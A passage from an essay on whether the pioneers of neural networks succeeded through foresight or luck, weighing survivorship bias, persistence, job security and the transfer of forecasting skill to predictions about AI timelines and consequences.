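The pioneers' critics were able people. Vapnik's work on learning theory was as distinguished as anything the pioneers had done, yet he lost his bet that people would stop using big neural networks. But being wrong doesn't always show bad judgement. *Predicting a hit*, a summary of Denrell and Fang's work, notes that so few technologies turn out to be disruptive that failing to foresee one may be "an indication of sound judgment". This excuses critics who merely thought success unlikely, but not those who said neural networks could never work, because they were wrong about what was possible, a question the pioneers understood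 better.

### People with the same reasons and other designs

Many people, including Rosenblatt, de Garis and Jeff Hawkins, accepted the argument from the brain, took the brain as their model, and built things that failed. The argument supports their projects as well as it supports the pioneers', so it can't explain why the pioneers succeeded and the others did not. The pioneers could also draw wrong conclusions from it, as Hinton did about networks with a great many layers.

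Neural networks were fashionable in the late 1980s, when DARPA and many companies were interested in them, and a researcher could easily have chosen them for that reason. The odds of choosing well by luck therefore depend on how exactly the winning bet is defined. A more exact definition leaves less room for luck, but fewer pioneers meet it. Thousands of people chose neural networks at some time. Far fewer were working in 2005 on large convolutional networks trained with backpropagation, which would have been a much better guess about what would win in 2012. LeCun had made that choice since 1989, but in 2005 Hinton was about to put his hopes in pretraining.

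*A normative theory of luck* also argues that when selection has already removed everyone who isn't highly skilled, the most successful of those who remain probably owe their lead to luck. The leading AI researchers of the 1990s had all passed that kind of selection, including those who chose support vector machines.

### Persistence as evidence

Researchers who bet on failed approaches can be as persistent as the pioneers, whose admirers give persistence special weight. Suppose 100 equally stubborn researchers are split evenly among ten approaches, and one approach eventually works. All 100 will have persisted for decades, but a journalist who interviews only the ten winners will conclude that persistence leads to success. Keohane reports that Denrell warned in 2003 about learning from successful companies in this way, with persistence as an example of a trait they share.

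People can know that a set of success stories is biased and still be influenced by it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. The examples influenced the bets even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

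Persistence could still be evidence of foresight if people with foresight are more likely to persist. Suppose that 90 percent of them would stay with the winning approach through the bad years, compared with 60 percent of the others. Then 45 of the 50 people with foresight and 54 of the 90 others remain, and the probability that one of those remaining has foresight rises from 36 percent to 45 percent. This calculation works only if "choosing the winner" meant taking it up initially. If it meant still working on it when it succeeded, the 36 percent already includes persistence, and adjusting for it would count the same evidence twice.

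The pioneers were stubborn about neural networks but fairly flexible about how to build them. Hinton has admitted that they did not realise the main problem was a lack of data and computing power, so they were not knowingly waiting for more of either. As a student he kept asking for another six months, which looks more like stubbornness than knowledge of how long the work would take. But stubbornness alone does not explain his willingness to change methods. He returned to backpropagation after abandoning it, and his team dropped pretraining from its main experiments in 2012.

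Secure jobs and funding helped the pioneers keep working on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio were professors, LeCun spent the early part of the lean period at Bell Labs, and from 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small programme that Hinton led and the other two joined. A researcher on a one-year contract in 1998 might have believed in neural networks just as firmly and still had to switch to something easier to publish. Security let the pioneers risk being wrong for a long time, but it does not explain why they wanted to stay, since a professor could have worked on support vector machines for the same salary and with more approval from colleagues. They most likely stayed because they believed, with good reason, that some form of neural network could work.

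### From choosing a direction to predicting dates and consequences

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. According to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's results, people who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on long-term ones and on topics outside their expertise. Hinton's accurate forecast of networks with a trillion weights should therefore count a little in favour of his other dated forecasts, just as his radiology forecast, which missed its date, should count against them. But Tetlock's results concern people who were good at forecasting, and choosing a research direction is a different task.

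Choosing well can even make a researcher's dates worse. *From Noise to Bias*, a study of how people choose and forecast new products, found in a model and five experiments that forecasts were unbiased across all products but too optimistic for the ones people chose to launch. The same thing could easily happen in research. Suppose that five approaches would each take 20 years, and that a researcher estimates them at 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 years. The average estimate is exactly right. But the researcher will naturally work on the approach that seems closest to success and announce that it needs 12 years, for a timing ratio of

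20 ÷ 12 = 1.7

This could explain much of the optimism of neural network enthusiasts, including those on the DARPA panels, even if they were neither foolish nor dishonest. It does not explain the date Hinton gave in 2015 for human-level AI, which he now considers far too late.

Pioneers may also judge a colleague's method better than their own. Quality Digest reports research in which creators predicted the success of innovations better than managers did, except when the innovations were their own. Similarly, LeCun's assessment of the Boltzmann machine proved more accurate than the early hopes of Hinton, its co-inventor.

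Predicting AI's consequences is even further from the skill that made the pioneers famous. Hinton's radiology forecast was better on image analysis than on hospitals' need for radiologists, which also depends on the law and on how managers spend their budgets. The economist Nouriel Roubini made a poor forecast on a topic closer to his own subject. He had become famous for warning in 2006 of the housing crash and recession that followed. Keohane notes that in January 2009 Roubini predicted oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, and it ended the year just under $80.

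The pioneers know more than most people about technical consequences, such as how a network might pick up behaviour that its makers did not intend, but less than many economists about wages. When they disagree on a question, Tetlock's data suggest averaging their forecasts rather than picking a favourite. According to Collins, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. But an average can't remove a mistake that everyone shares, and the pioneers may share some because they learned from one another for decades.
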